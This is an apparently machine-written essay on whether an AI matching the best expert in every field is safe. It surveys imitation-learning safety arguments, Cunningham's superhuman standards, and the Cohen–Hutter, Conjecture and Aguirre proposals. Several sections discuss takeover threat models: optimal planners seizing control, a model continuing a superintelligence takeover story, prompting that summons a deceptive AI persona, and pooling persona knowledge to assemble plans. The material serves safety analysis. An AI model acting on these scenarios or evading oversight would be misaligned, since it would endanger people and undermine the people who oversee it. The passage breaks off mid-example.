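# Is an AI that matches experts in every field, but beats none of them, safe or dangerous?

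## What it means to exceed people in breadth but not in depth

Imitation learning trains an AI system to copy people. Developers collect records of what people did or wrote, then adjust the system until it predicts as accurately as possible what those people would do next. An imitation learner, or imitator, learns this way and gets no reward for doing better than the people it copies, who are called its demonstrators.

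The best-known imitators are large language models, the text-based systems behind chatbots. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how they start out in pre-training, where the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book or a forum conversation, and has to predict what comes next. Predicting well takes more than a feel for phrasing. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the procedure for multiplying large numbers, and continuing an argument on a web forum requires some representation of the people arguing and what they want.

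Formally, predicting text is a case of copying behaviour. *Behavior cloning* is the plainest imitation-learning algorithm, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that pre-training is equivalent to one version of it, in which each action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Out of all the policies $\pi$ that the model could learn, where a policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, training looks for the one that maximises

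$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h^i \mid z^i, a_{1:h-1}^i)$$

Here $z^i$ is the context that opens document $i$, and $a_h^i$ is the token its author wrote in position $h$. The sum goes up whenever the model gives more probability to what the author wrote, whether or not the author was right, so a model gains as much by predicting a common mistake as by predicting a correct answer.

### Why a copy of everyone sounds like a specialist

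One might expect a copy of everybody to be about as good as the average person. It usually does better, because, as Cunningham (2023) argued in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, people tend to write about what they know. Most of the detailed text about groundwater comes from people who study groundwater. A model that predicts the typical answer to each question will therefore sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. (It will also sound like an astrologer on astrology.)

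Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write the same idea as a formula. Suppose expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A model that imitates the combined writing of $k$ experts aims at the mixture

$$\bar f(y \mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

where $g(i \mid x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ came from expert $i$. That weight changes with the question. If lawyers write nine tenths of everything on contract law, their answers carry nine tenths of the weight there, even if lawyers are one writer in a hundred overall. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold if the model is to beat both of them: across the test questions, the expert who gives the better answer must also tend to be the likelier author.

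They tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They built a network of invented facts, divided it into 5,000 clusters, and created simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of it and held false beliefs about the rest. The experts then wrote paragraphs, keeping to their own subjects to varying degrees. With enough experts, the trained model completed the facts with near-perfect accuracy, and it did better the more the experts stuck to what they knew. This is a toy setting, in which the sentences follow templates and the researchers control how closely the experts stick to what they know. Nobody controls this for real writers, and Cunningham gives conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as subjects where the most talkative people may be the least accurate. On those subjects an imitator could do worse than an average person.

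Imitating people can produce a system unlike any one of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that imitation would not necessarily hold a system at human level, because developers train these systems on almost every source of written text rather than on one person. The resulting system could plan with a range of knowledge that no individual has.

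### Breadth and depth

*Breadth* is the number of fields in which a system performs at expert level, and *depth* is how well it performs within one field compared with the best people in it. A system with *breadth-only superhuman capability* matches the best experts in every field but exceeds them in none, so it knows more overall than any one person.

Some proposals for safer AI aim for systems that stay within human limits. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a research plan from the AI safety company Conjecture, sets out to build "predictably boundable systems", a more modest goal than building a powerful AI with the right values. Today's leading models exceed people in more than breadth, because further training that rewards results has already made them better than the best people in some fields. The question is therefore about a class of designs, and about how much of the danger in any system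 comes from its breadth.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses breadth and depth to classify progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It measures depth against people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. "Exceptional" performance means at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and "superhuman" means outperforming every human. A system that exceeds people only in breadth stops at "exceptional" however many fields it covers, because in each field at least one person matches it. Morris and colleagues still expect many of the concerns about existential risk to emerge at the exceptional level as well as the superhuman one.

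Their scheme has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five degrees, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. The objection seems right here, since a system that matches experts in three neighbouring fields raises different worries from one that matches them in three hundred. Real systems are also uneven. Morris and colleagues note that a general system may perform at a higher level on some tasks than on most. A system that exactly matches the best expert in every field is an idealisation that lets us consider the effects of breadth separately from those of greater depth.

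### Four standards of "superhuman"

Cunningham offers four standards that a machine might have to meet to count as superhuman, and they help to locate the breadth-only system exactly. Take a set of questions $q$ with numerical answers. Let $a(q)$ be the correct answer, $\bar a(q)$ the computer's answer, and $\hat a_i(q)$ the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people. $E$ stands for the average over the questions. In every case the left-hand side is the computer's average squared error, and the standards differ in what it has to match. With the notation slightly tidied, they are:

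- **Weak.** The computer's error is no larger than the error of a typical person:
$$E[(a-\bar a)^2] \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$$
- **Medium.** The computer's error is no larger than that of the crowd's average answer:
$$E[(a-\bar a)^2] \le E\Big[\Big(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat a_i\Big)^2\Big]$$
- **Strong.** The computer's error is no larger than that of the one person who does best over the whole set:
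$$E[(a-\bar a)^2] \le \min_{i}E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$$
- **Super-strong.** The computer's error is no larger than that of a different champion for each question, whoever does best on it:
$$E[(a-\bar a)^2] \le E\big[\min_{i}\,(a-\hat a_i)^2\big]$$

The strong and super-strong standards differ only in where the minimum is taken, but the effect is large. Under the strong standard, the computer competes with one person who has to answer every question. Under the super-strong standard, it competes with the best person for each question, such as a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. The breadth-only system equals the best human on each question but is never better. It still passes the super-strong standard, because Cunningham writes all four standards with "less than or equal to", so a tie is enough.

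Cunningham points out that the medium and strong standards have no fixed order, since the crowd's average can be better or worse than the best individual. The crowd's average and the super-strong standard have no fixed order either. Suppose the true answer is 100 and two people say 90 and 110. Their average is exactly right, but each person is off by 10. A machine that only matches the best individual on this question does worse than the crowd's average, and a machine that averages the two answers does better than either person.

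So imitation does not by itself guarantee a breadth-only system, because an imitator may fall short of that level or exceed it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. According to Abreu and colleagues, the model reached a rating of about 1500 after imitating players rated 1000. It did this by always choosing its most probable move, which works like a majority vote and cancels mistakes that different players make independently. A rating of 1500 is far below a grandmaster's, so the model surpassed the players it imitated but not the best humans. But if a model imitated the best humans, and their mistakes were independent, the same averaging would produce some depth as well as breadth.

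### A biologist, a chemist and a programmer

The table uses invented scores, out of 10, to illustrate why this matters. The last column is a *joint task*, meaning one that needs expertise from two or more fields. Suppose the task is to design a device that detects a bacterium in drinking water, which takes knowledge of the organism, a reagent that reacts to it, and software to read the signal. The joint task gets the score of the weakest skill it needs, on the assumption that a perfect reagent is of little use if the software doesn't run.

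| | Biology | Chemistry | Computing | Joint task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chemist | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Programmer | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Model | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Perfectly cooperating team | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Across the three single fields, the model averages 9 and the best individual averages about 4.7, so the model beats every person by a wide margin when each has to answer everything. It only ties the best person in each field, 9 to 9, which fits the definition of a breadth-only system.

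If we count the joint task as a fourth question, the average of the best human scores on each question falls to 7.25, because the best human score on the joint task is only 2. The model still averages 9, so it goes from level with the super-strong standard to well above it, even though the model itself has not changed. Cunningham allows the average to run over all questions or some subset, and the choice of subset decides the result in this case.

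The debate depends first on whether "matches experts everywhere" covers joint tasks. If it means "in every field", the model in the table qualifies, even though it does joint work that no individual can do. If it means "on every task", that model is ruled out, and the description would instead fit one that scores 9 in each field and 2 on the combination. Such a model would be peculiar, because it could explain the reagent to a chemist and the software to a programmer but would fail when one person asked for both. It would need *partitioned knowledge*, which a model can use only while imitating the kind of person it came from. The model in the table has *pooled knowledge*, which it learned from different people and can use together in one answer or plan.

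Abreu and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms. In "skill selection", at least one expert knows the answer and the model only has to pick that expert's answer. "Skill generalization" means answering questions that no single expert can, such as whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal, which a cryptographer and a lawyer would have to work out together. Doing well at selection doesn't show that a model can generalize, so the 9 in the model's last column is an assumption. Cunningham thinks an imitator could reach that score by interpolating between what different people know.

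The weakest-skill rule is also an assumption, and it favours the model. If the joint score were the average of the three skills, the experts would get between 4.3 and 4.7 instead of 2, and the model's lead would shrink from 7 points to a little over 4. The scores also don't account for people learning new skills or getting help. A biologist can learn a fair amount of programming in a year, or ask a programmer. How much a model adds to what the biologist can do depends on the task and the time available.

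### One expert, a team or an institution

The other dispute is over whom to compare the model with. On the joint task, it beats a single expert 9 to 2, but it has no advantage over a team of all three experts cooperating perfectly.

Most definitions of AI capability compare an AI with one person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for instance, defines AGI by whether an AI can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. But most difficult work is already beyond any individual. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which treats more kinds of illness than anyone on its staff could. That breadth doesn't make hospitals dangerous, so exceeding one person in breadth is not enough to make an AI dangerous.

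Real teams don't cooperate perfectly, though, so the table overstates their performance. AI Impacts lists experiments in which groups mostly outperformed individuals, but the gains were inconsistent. In a 1952 study of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than groups of two. A 2015 study found that groups who had worked together before were better at detecting deception than newly formed ones. If a real team loses 2 points to misunderstandings and handovers, it scores 7 on the joint task, and a model that combines its knowledge without those losses is ahead again.

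Unlike a small team, an institution rivals such an AI with large numbers of people as well as mixed skills. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished superintelligence of speed, of collective organisation and of quality, and corporations come closest to the collective kind. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, how much large numbers help depends on how well the task can be divided. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little more than send its strongest player, and when the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against "the World", Kasparov won.

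One copy of a breadth-only model has all the skills needed to build an airliner but can do far less work than Boeing's whole workforce, so Boeing should easily beat it at building one. But Arbital suggests that setting a corporation's overall direction is more like playing Go than designing an aircraft, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. If that is right, a model that only equals the best human strategist could out-plan a large company while being far worse at the company's actual business. The claim that such a system is "no more capable than organisations that already exist" therefore combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

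## The case that matching experts everywhere is an acceptable limit

The most familiar reason for accepting a breadth-only system is that hospitals, universities and companies already exceed any one person in breadth, and hardly anyone worries that they will take over the world. The *team argument* built on this has four premises:

1. Within each field, a breadth-only system can do nothing that the best human expert can't.
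2. Universities, companies and governments already bring experts from every field together, so they can already do the joint tasks that such a system could do.
3. Laws, competitors and internal rules stop these institutions from causing a global catastrophe.
4. The same restraints would work on the system and on whoever runs it.

If all four are true, the system is one more capable institution in a world that already has many.

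By definition, the system can't beat the best expert in any field. Institutions can already do roughly the same joint tasks, although teams lose time and information in working together. A system on a par with a good company also wouldn't count as a collective superintelligence, since, according to AISafety.info, Bostrom reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups. The claim that existing restraints prevent catastrophe is more doubtful. States and trading companies have enslaved and killed millions of people, and several governments have nuclear weapons. Still, humanity has survived its institutions so far, and the argument depends only on that continuing.

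The weakest premise is that the restraints on institutions would also work on an AI system, because much of the restraint on an institution comes from the people in it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that a rich person with bad intentions could already hire a team of chemists to develop a chemical weapon. But it isn't easy to get that much money, find the chemists and talk them into something so plainly illegal and dangerous. A chemist can refuse, or call the police. An AI system with the same knowledge and more loyalty to its user would remove that obstacle. So even if the team argument is right about a breadth-only system's abilities, we still need to know how the system would use them.

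### Would an imitator do what no person has done?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, offer an answer. They consider one outcome, in which an imitation learner gains enough control over humanity to leave everyone defenceless, and then causes or allows human extinction. They think this very unlikely, on four premises:

1. Training pushes an imitation learner towards behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a person's.
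2. An advanced imitation learner will get close to that target.
3. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
4. Very few people who did gain it would accept human extinction.

A system that took control and then let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a person on both counts.

The argument depends on what training rewards. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning, which rewards results, to train a system to raise a factory's output. Any strategy that raises output earns reward, including ones that would horrify the factory's owners. A system trained to imitate the factory's manager scores worse whenever it does something the manager wouldn't, so more training makes it more like the manager. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from imitation should have to justify every step with great care.

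Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved a formal result along these lines in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, for an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask the demonstrator for guidance. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability under the imitator has an upper limit. This holds for any event, so nobody has to list the dangers in advance. The imitator also needs to ask for guidance less and less often. A language model trained on an archive of old text differs from this imitator because it can't ask the people who wrote the text what they would do next.

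One objection to the historical premise is that nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. Many rulers have taken all the power they could get. If an imitator had human motives and more than human abilities, its resemblance to people might not be very reassuring. The premise about extinction is more plausible, since even a tyrant usually wants subjects. The argument is therefore stronger against the risk of extinction than against the risk of a dictatorship run by or through an AI.

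Cohen and Hutter never discuss breadth. They write about imitating "a human", but Bengio and colleagues object that the usual training data comes from nearly everyone who has written anything. Readers could tell that no single person wrote a page combining first-rate virology with first-rate contract law, so a perfect imitator of individuals could use only one person's knowledge at a time. For a system that pools knowledge, the first premise would have to be about behaviour indistinguishable from that of some group of people. The conclusion would still be plausible, because no group has ever gained total control over humanity either, but it would then depend on how much more the system can do than the groups that have tried.

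### Optimal planners and fictional villains

Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper answering six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Several involve a goal-seeking subroutine that takes control of the imitator. Cohen and Hutter reply in part that such a subroutine would have no reason to model its effects on the outside world. Two other arguments are about what an imitator would learn to imitate.

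In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger reasoned that people's decisions come partly from planning, so a system that imitates those decisions well will probably learn to plan. But it won't learn to plan exactly as people do, and the difference could be dangerous. For example, a person might plan only so many steps ahead, while the AI learns a version of the same process with no such limit. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered and noted that small errors of imitation might be fairly harmless.

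Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in terms of simplicity. Learning algorithms tend to favour simple explanations, and "achieve this goal" is often simpler than "achieve this goal the way a person would". An imitator might therefore learn optimal planning instead of human planning. The optimal way to achieve almost anything may include taking control of the world first, to reduce the risk of failure.

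They reply that human records don't look anything like that. People agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, or spend decades making computer chips smaller, but nobody has ever secured control of the world as a preliminary step. To see why this matters for training, let $\pi_H$ be a model that plans as people do and $\pi_O$ a model that plans optimally. Under the scoring rule for text prediction, the human-like model's lead over the optimal one on a series of recorded actions $a_t$ is

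$$\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_H(a_t)}{\pi_O(a_t)}$$

The term is zero when the two models give an action the same probability. But when a real author spends the afternoon rewording a paragraph, the optimal planner predicts this much worse than the other model does, because it puts most of its probability on a bid for world power and almost none on what the author actually did.

Cohen and Hutter think an imitator would need a strangely cumbersome account of the whole dataset to plan optimally in the few situations where all the recorded actions happened to be optimal, and like a person in the rest. Developers also couldn't easily create a dataset of only optimal actions, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

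The reply works well against a planner that always behaves bizarrely, but less well against Krueger's own example. Someone who plans ten years ahead and someone who plans a thousand years ahead may write the same next sentence in almost every document, and those sentences add nothing to the sum. Training can separate the two only if the records include decisions that the longer view would have changed. Cohen and Hutter address the related concern that a learner might settle on an explanation very close to the right one. They expect an advanced algorithm to make the small correction if it improves the fit. But if the records contain no relevant decision, the correction doesn't improve the fit, and training won't push the algorithm to make it.

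The other argument comes from a 2022 short story by the writer Gwern Branwen. In Cohen and Hutter's version, a text-imitating model comes to treat its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as such stories usually go, and takes over the world. (Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss, not likely.)

Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing would lead the model to favor this account of its data over the true one, which is that people on Earth wrote it. Somebody could set up the story deliberately, as happened with ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose creator instructed it to destroy humanity. But even then, the model would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. They can write that the villain seized the power grid but can't supply the steps that would do it. Even if you wrote such a story with your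 character's actions connected directly to the internet, the character wouldn't take over the real world, and neither would a model imitating you.

The case for a breadth-only system depends heavily on the claim that people "are not able to generate such plans". This is surely true of novelists, and it may be true of every individual expert, since a workable plan would probably need several kinds of expertise at once. But a model that could fill in each chapter with a different specialist's knowledge would no longer be imitating any single author, so individual authors' ignorance would be weaker evidence about what it could write.

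Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitation learners more leniently than systems trained to plan competently over the long term. The leading chatbots wouldn't qualify for this leniency. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement-learning agents that are penalized for straying from a purely predictive model. The paper also shows that this penalty doesn't reliably control them.

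### The source as a ceiling

A simpler argument for imitation is about ability, and it has three premises:

1. Even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the source it imitates.
2. The sources are people.
3. Society can cope with systems that perform as well as people do.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, state the first premise almost word for word, but they treat it as a drawback, while someone who wants a limit can see it as an advantage. They wanted a training method that would keep working at superhuman levels, and concluded that imitation was unlikely to be competitive in the longer term. They thought it might still be useful as a stepping stone, because imitators could serve as research assistants on safer ways of building stronger systems.

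Leike and colleagues mention that an imitator can exceed the ceiling by carrying out the same actions as people faster and more reliably, without their inconsistencies. The chess model that outplayed everyone in its training data shows the effect of removing those inconsistencies. "As well as the source" is also ambiguous when there are many sources, because it could mean as well as any one of them or as well as all of them together.

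They comment on breadth only indirectly, and their remark suggests the limit may be lower than it looks. A crucial insight sometimes comes from an analogy with a problem in a different field, and the thinking behind it may leave little trace in what the person does. A system that learns from actions alone might therefore have trouble copying that thinking. If so, an imitator could match experts in every field and still miss some connections that a well-read human would make.

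Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose a different limit, on what people ask a model to produce. They suppose that a language model predicts what text would appear in the world, given the text in its prompt. The model might be able to produce work beyond anything people could manage, but asking for it is dangerous because the most likely author of such work is an AI. The model would then predict what that AI, which might be hostile, would write.

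A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the model believes that 1% of documents of a certain type come from an AI. Suppose also that an AI author would produce a brilliant solution one time in ten, and a human author one time in 10,000. If the prompt implies that the solution is brilliant, the probability that an AI wrote it is

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.1}{0.01\times 0.1+0.99\times 0.0001}\approx 0.91$$

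If the prompt asks for an ordinary answer, which both authors produce equally often, the probability stays at 1%. One remedy Hubinger and colleagues consider is therefore to ask for less, starting with work that a typical person could produce. With careful prompts, they hope to raise the safe limit to what "any conceivable human or group of humans" could do. They see essentially no safe way to prompt for work beyond the ability of any conceivable human society.

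Because the words "or group" allow for several people working together, breadth is fine by this reasoning as long as the request is for something people would plausibly produce. Teams of a biologist, a chemist and a programmer really do design things like the device for detecting bacteria in drinking water, so a prompt can present the design as such a team's work. Presenting it as one amateur's weekend project makes an AI author more likely, because amateurs almost never produce such a design in a weekend.

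Running the AI many times brings back some of the danger. Hubinger and colleagues calculate that if each independent run has a probability $p$ of imitating a deceptive AI, one should expect the first such imitation after about $1/p$ runs. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one in a thousand runs is about 63%.

### A system that could take a person's place

The arguments so far rely on a limit that comes with the training method. Conjecture wants to build the limit in. A cognitive emulation, or CoEm, would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It wouldn't simulate a brain. Its builders would reproduce the steps of human reasoning in components they understand, and keep to a minimum what Conjecture calls "Magic", meaning computation that works without anybody knowing how. The case for such systems runs as follows:

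1. People have long experience of building institutions that are fairly safe and useful when everyone in them has human abilities.
2. Ordinary laws and regulations assume abilities in that range, and would fail for an AI outside it.
3. Developers can understand a CoEm well enough to keep it inside the range.
4. A CoEm could therefore replace a person in any institution without breaking it or greatly changing how it works.

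Conjecture uses the last point to test whether a developer has built a CoEm. It claims only that we know from experience where human thinking works tolerably well and how badly it tends to fail. It doesn't assume that people are good or that human minds would cope with every situation.

A breadth-only system does poorly on this test. When one employee at a company approves payments and another runs the computers, the split prevents fraud partly because the first employee doesn't know how to alter the computer records. If a breadth-only system takes over the approvals, some of that protection disappears, even though the system is no better at approving payments than the employee was. Such rules depend on a limit to how many things one person knows, as well as how well they know them.

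Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation (CoEm) proposal seems to accept matching experts everywhere as a limit, since it aims to keep AI out of dangerous regimes of "intelligence and generality". But it lends little support to accepting a single opaque model that has learned every field from the internet, which is close to the opposite of a CoEm. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) lists maximum generality as part of the risky default path and recommends training models for specific, predictable tasks. It also rules out autonomous agents and swarms, and keeps a human involved. People could still combine the task-specific models with ordinary software into useful general systems.

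The proposal also leaves misuse unsolved, which is a large part of the problem for a system whose main strength is wide knowledge. Conjecture admits that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster, and describes its aim as moving from a world where things always go wrong to one where they don't have to.

In the comments under Conjecture's proposal, one reader disputed the claim that people know how to run safe institutions at the human level, pointing out that corporate leaders and organisations that call themselves safety-minded are racing to build dangerous AI. Another replied that food companies don't knowingly poison their customers and that medicine now does more good than harm, both improvements on Victorian times. Both readers have a point, because institutions made of people prevent many familiar harms but have had much less practice with a technology that gives an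 advantage to whoever moves first.

Other readers complained that the proposal lists desirable properties without explaining how to achieve them. Conjecture had withheld most technical details because, it said, other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. That leaves outsiders little reason to believe that developers could keep a CoEm within human limits, and the rest of the argument depends on that premise.

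It is also unclear what a safe CoEm would achieve. Conjecture hopes that such systems would greatly speed up research on controlling more powerful AI. One CoEm working at human speed would contribute roughly as much as one more researcher. Speeding up the research greatly would take thousands of them, or much faster ones, and existing laws and institutions have never dealt with workers like that.

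### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, divides the danger up differently. *Autonomy* is how independently a system acts, *generality* is how broad and adaptable it is, and *intelligence* is how well it does cognitive tasks. The argument has three premises:

1. The most acute risks come from systems that combine very high autonomy, generality and intelligence.
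2. Developers can build useful systems that lack at least one of the three, or keep it under reliable control.
3. Governments can manage the risks of those systems, much as they manage other powerful technologies.

Aguirre proposes that the law treat AI systems more lightly if they lack at least one of three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very capable. A third kind of system is general and highly capable but passive, so it can do little on its own initiative. Developers who build the dangerous combination of all three would face strict liability, which makes them responsible for harm even if nobody can show they were careless. In some cases, executives could face criminal charges. Aguirre expects most companies to avoid the combination until they can make it safe,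 and adds limits on computing power as a backstop.

Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can also learn new skills. Aguirre writes that no human has this kind of intelligence, but large groups of top experts would have it if someone could combine them. Because the definition says "at or above", a system that only matches the best experts in every field would qualify, if it can also learn and act on its own.

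A breadth-only system already has very high generality and expert-level intelligence, so only limited autonomy could keep it out of the danger zone. Aguirre's argument therefore supports a system that answers questions from every field and waits for people to act on the answers, but not the same system running a company. Aguirre prefers to get broad ability from many narrower tools working together under human supervision. Society already has plenty of nuclear physicists, so it can give them better tools instead of building an artificial one.

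Aguirre admits that keeping autonomy low may be difficult. Improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Developers could train systems to plan poorly, or build "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either restriction would make the system less useful, so a competitor would have a reason to remove it.

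The scheme also makes exceptions for dangerous subjects and for public release. An expert virology system should probably face tighter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Users can usually remove the safeguards from a powerful model released for anyone to modify, so Aguirre would restrict such releases as governments restrict details of nuclear technology. Aguirre describes the remaining tools only as "probably manageable", and only while they are about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. The leading models are now well beyond that level.

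### What each argument allows

The writers who discuss breadth directly also restrict it. Conjecture limits generality, and Aguirre accepts very broad expertise only where another property stays low or under control. Cohen and Hutter, Leike and colleagues, and Hubinger and colleagues put no limit on the number of fields, but readers have to infer their views on breadth from what they write about imitating a person, a source or a group. The team argument is the only defence of breadth itself, and it depends on the assumption that an AI system would be as easy to restrain as an institution full of people.

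| Argument | Breadth | Agency | Many copies | Open access | Premise it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team argument | Yes, directly | Yes, as for an institution | Treats each as another institution | Outside the argument | Restraints on groups of people also work on the system |
| Cohen and Hutter | Yes, by implication | Only as people show it | Outside the argument | Lighter rules than for long-term planners | A good imitator won't do what no person has done |
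| Leike and colleagues | Yes, by implication | Yes, as research assistants | Yes, to improve copies of expert reasoning | Outside the argument | An imitator can't outperform its source |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Up to that of a human group, by implication | Prediction only | Risk grows with each independent run | Needs careful prompting | The model predicts people, not a hostile AI |
| Conjecture | Limited, directly | No autonomous agents | No swarms | Needs careful users | Developers can understand and enforce human limits |
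| Aguirre | Yes, directly, if another property is low or controlled | Only in narrow or weaker systems | Sees no need for a million digital experts | Not for powerful models | Developers can keep one of the three properties low or controlled |

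## Whether a model that learned from many experts can join their knowledge

Cohen and Hutter's claim that a text-imitating model couldn't write a working takeover plan depends on the ignorance of individual authors. But the model learns from nearly everyone, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so what one author doesn't know may not limit it. (Speed and software tools would also help it carry out the plan, but those are separate advantages.)

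Call an imaginary writer with everyone's knowledge a composite author. To succeed where every individual would fail, a composite author needs four things to be true:

1. For each step of the plan, somebody has written down the necessary knowledge, or the model can work it out from what people have written.
2. The model can use all of this knowledge in one document, whoever it is imitating.
3. It gets the connections between steps right, including connections that nobody has written about because nobody works in both fields.
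4. Something leads it to write the best plan it can, instead of the plan a typical author would write.

Pre-training makes the fourth condition harder to meet. When a model imitates a novelist, it scores best by predicting the novelist's engineering mistakes, even if it has learned more engineering than the novelist. It could therefore contain the knowledge for a much better plan and never write that plan, unless a prompt or further training gets it to.

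The third condition is hard to meet because the chance of an error grows with each connection between fields. Suppose a plan depends on ten such connections, and the model has an independent 60% chance of getting each one right. If nobody corrects its mistakes, the plan works about 0.6% of the time. At 95% per connection, it works about 60% of the time.

The second condition matters well beyond takeover plans. People worry that a system's breadth gives it an accurate picture of power, helps criminals who need several kinds of expertise, and gives it leverage no single expert has. All three worries assume that the model's knowledge is pooled.

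### What an imitator of many people might learn

Bengio and colleagues also write that the text in a prompt tends to bring out a particular persona, meaning the type of person likely to have written it. They worry that some personas are malicious, but personas might also keep the model's knowledge of different fields apart. A typical chemist doesn't know much contract law, so a good imitation of one shouldn't either.

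AI safety researchers have sketched several accounts of what happens inside such a model. These are speculative. Their proposers had thought about them for less than an hour and expected each to be wrong as stated. But the accounts make usefully different predictions:

| What the model learns | Prompting for joined expertise | Further training | Consequence for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate imitation of each kind of person | Produces a blend that still resembles an ordinary person | Shifts the model to a slightly different person | The ignorance of individuals is a real limit |
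| A map of possible people, where each position unlocks some knowledge and suppresses the rest | Works only if some position unlocks both subjects | Doesn't easily produce a system that uses everything | Knowledge stays partitioned within each prompt |
| One superhuman reasoner, plus memorised limits for each kind of person | A sufficiently unusual prompt may escape the limits | Can remove the limits fairly quickly | The limit is thin |
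| General knowledge of the world, plus a model of what each writer knows | Can describe a new kind of writer who knows both subjects | Can set the writer to "someone who knows everything" | The limit depends on whom the model is imitating |

It is hard to tell from ordinary text which account is right. Suppose a model continues a letter by a doctor in 1850. If the model has learned to imitate separate people, the doctor it imitates has never heard of antibiotics. If it has one superhuman reasoner, that reasoner knows about antibiotics and leaves them out. Both models could write the same letter, but only the second could be made to discuss antibiotics by relaxing the limit that keeps them out.

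The essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives a reason to doubt the first account. Predicting what many people will write is harder than being any one of them, and the essay argues that learning to be each person and then working out which one to be isn't the best way to do it. On this view, it would be surprising if a model trained for that task thought as people do. This is a good argument against the model being a simple collection of human minds, but it doesn't settle whether the model's knowledge is pooled, since a model that thinks in an alien way could also keep its knowledge in separate parts.

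A more direct argument against partition is that a large model has memorised more than any person. It has read more of Wikipedia, and code in more programming languages, than anyone has, and a user with enough different prompts can get more out of it than any individual knows. Partition would be a firm limit only if no prompt and no further training could ever bring this knowledge together. That is a strong claim, because it requires that the network can only ever produce subsets of its knowledge that match what real people know.

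A model's knowledge might still be partitioned in a weaker sense, where many prompts together may reach all of it but no single prompt can. For example, some knowledge might come out only when the text sounds as if an American gun-rights activist wrote it. This would make partition a much poorer safeguard, because a user or a simple program could put a question to the biologist persona and paste the answer into a prompt for the chemist persona. Partition would still make it hard for the model to notice, without help, that a fact from one field matters in another.

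How the user phrases the request may also matter. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks where Venus will be on June 16, the model should answer as an astronomer would, without using the pattern. If the prompt is the beginning of an observation record for June 16, the model may use the pattern, because it affects what the record would contain. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* makes a similar point about text in general, describing people as only "the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard". A model can learn from what people recorded about the world, as well as from what they understood about it.

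### How two partial records can answer a new question

Cunningham's argument for interpolation shows how joined knowledge can go beyond what any contributor knows. Here is a version with an invented farm. Suppose a field's yield, measured against the local average, depends on irrigation, fertiliser and mulch:

$$y = q_1w_1+q_2w_2+q_3w_3$$

Each $q$ is $+1$ if the farmer uses that treatment and $-1$ if not, and each $w$ is the size of that treatment's effect. The true effects are 5, 2 and 1, but nobody knows this.

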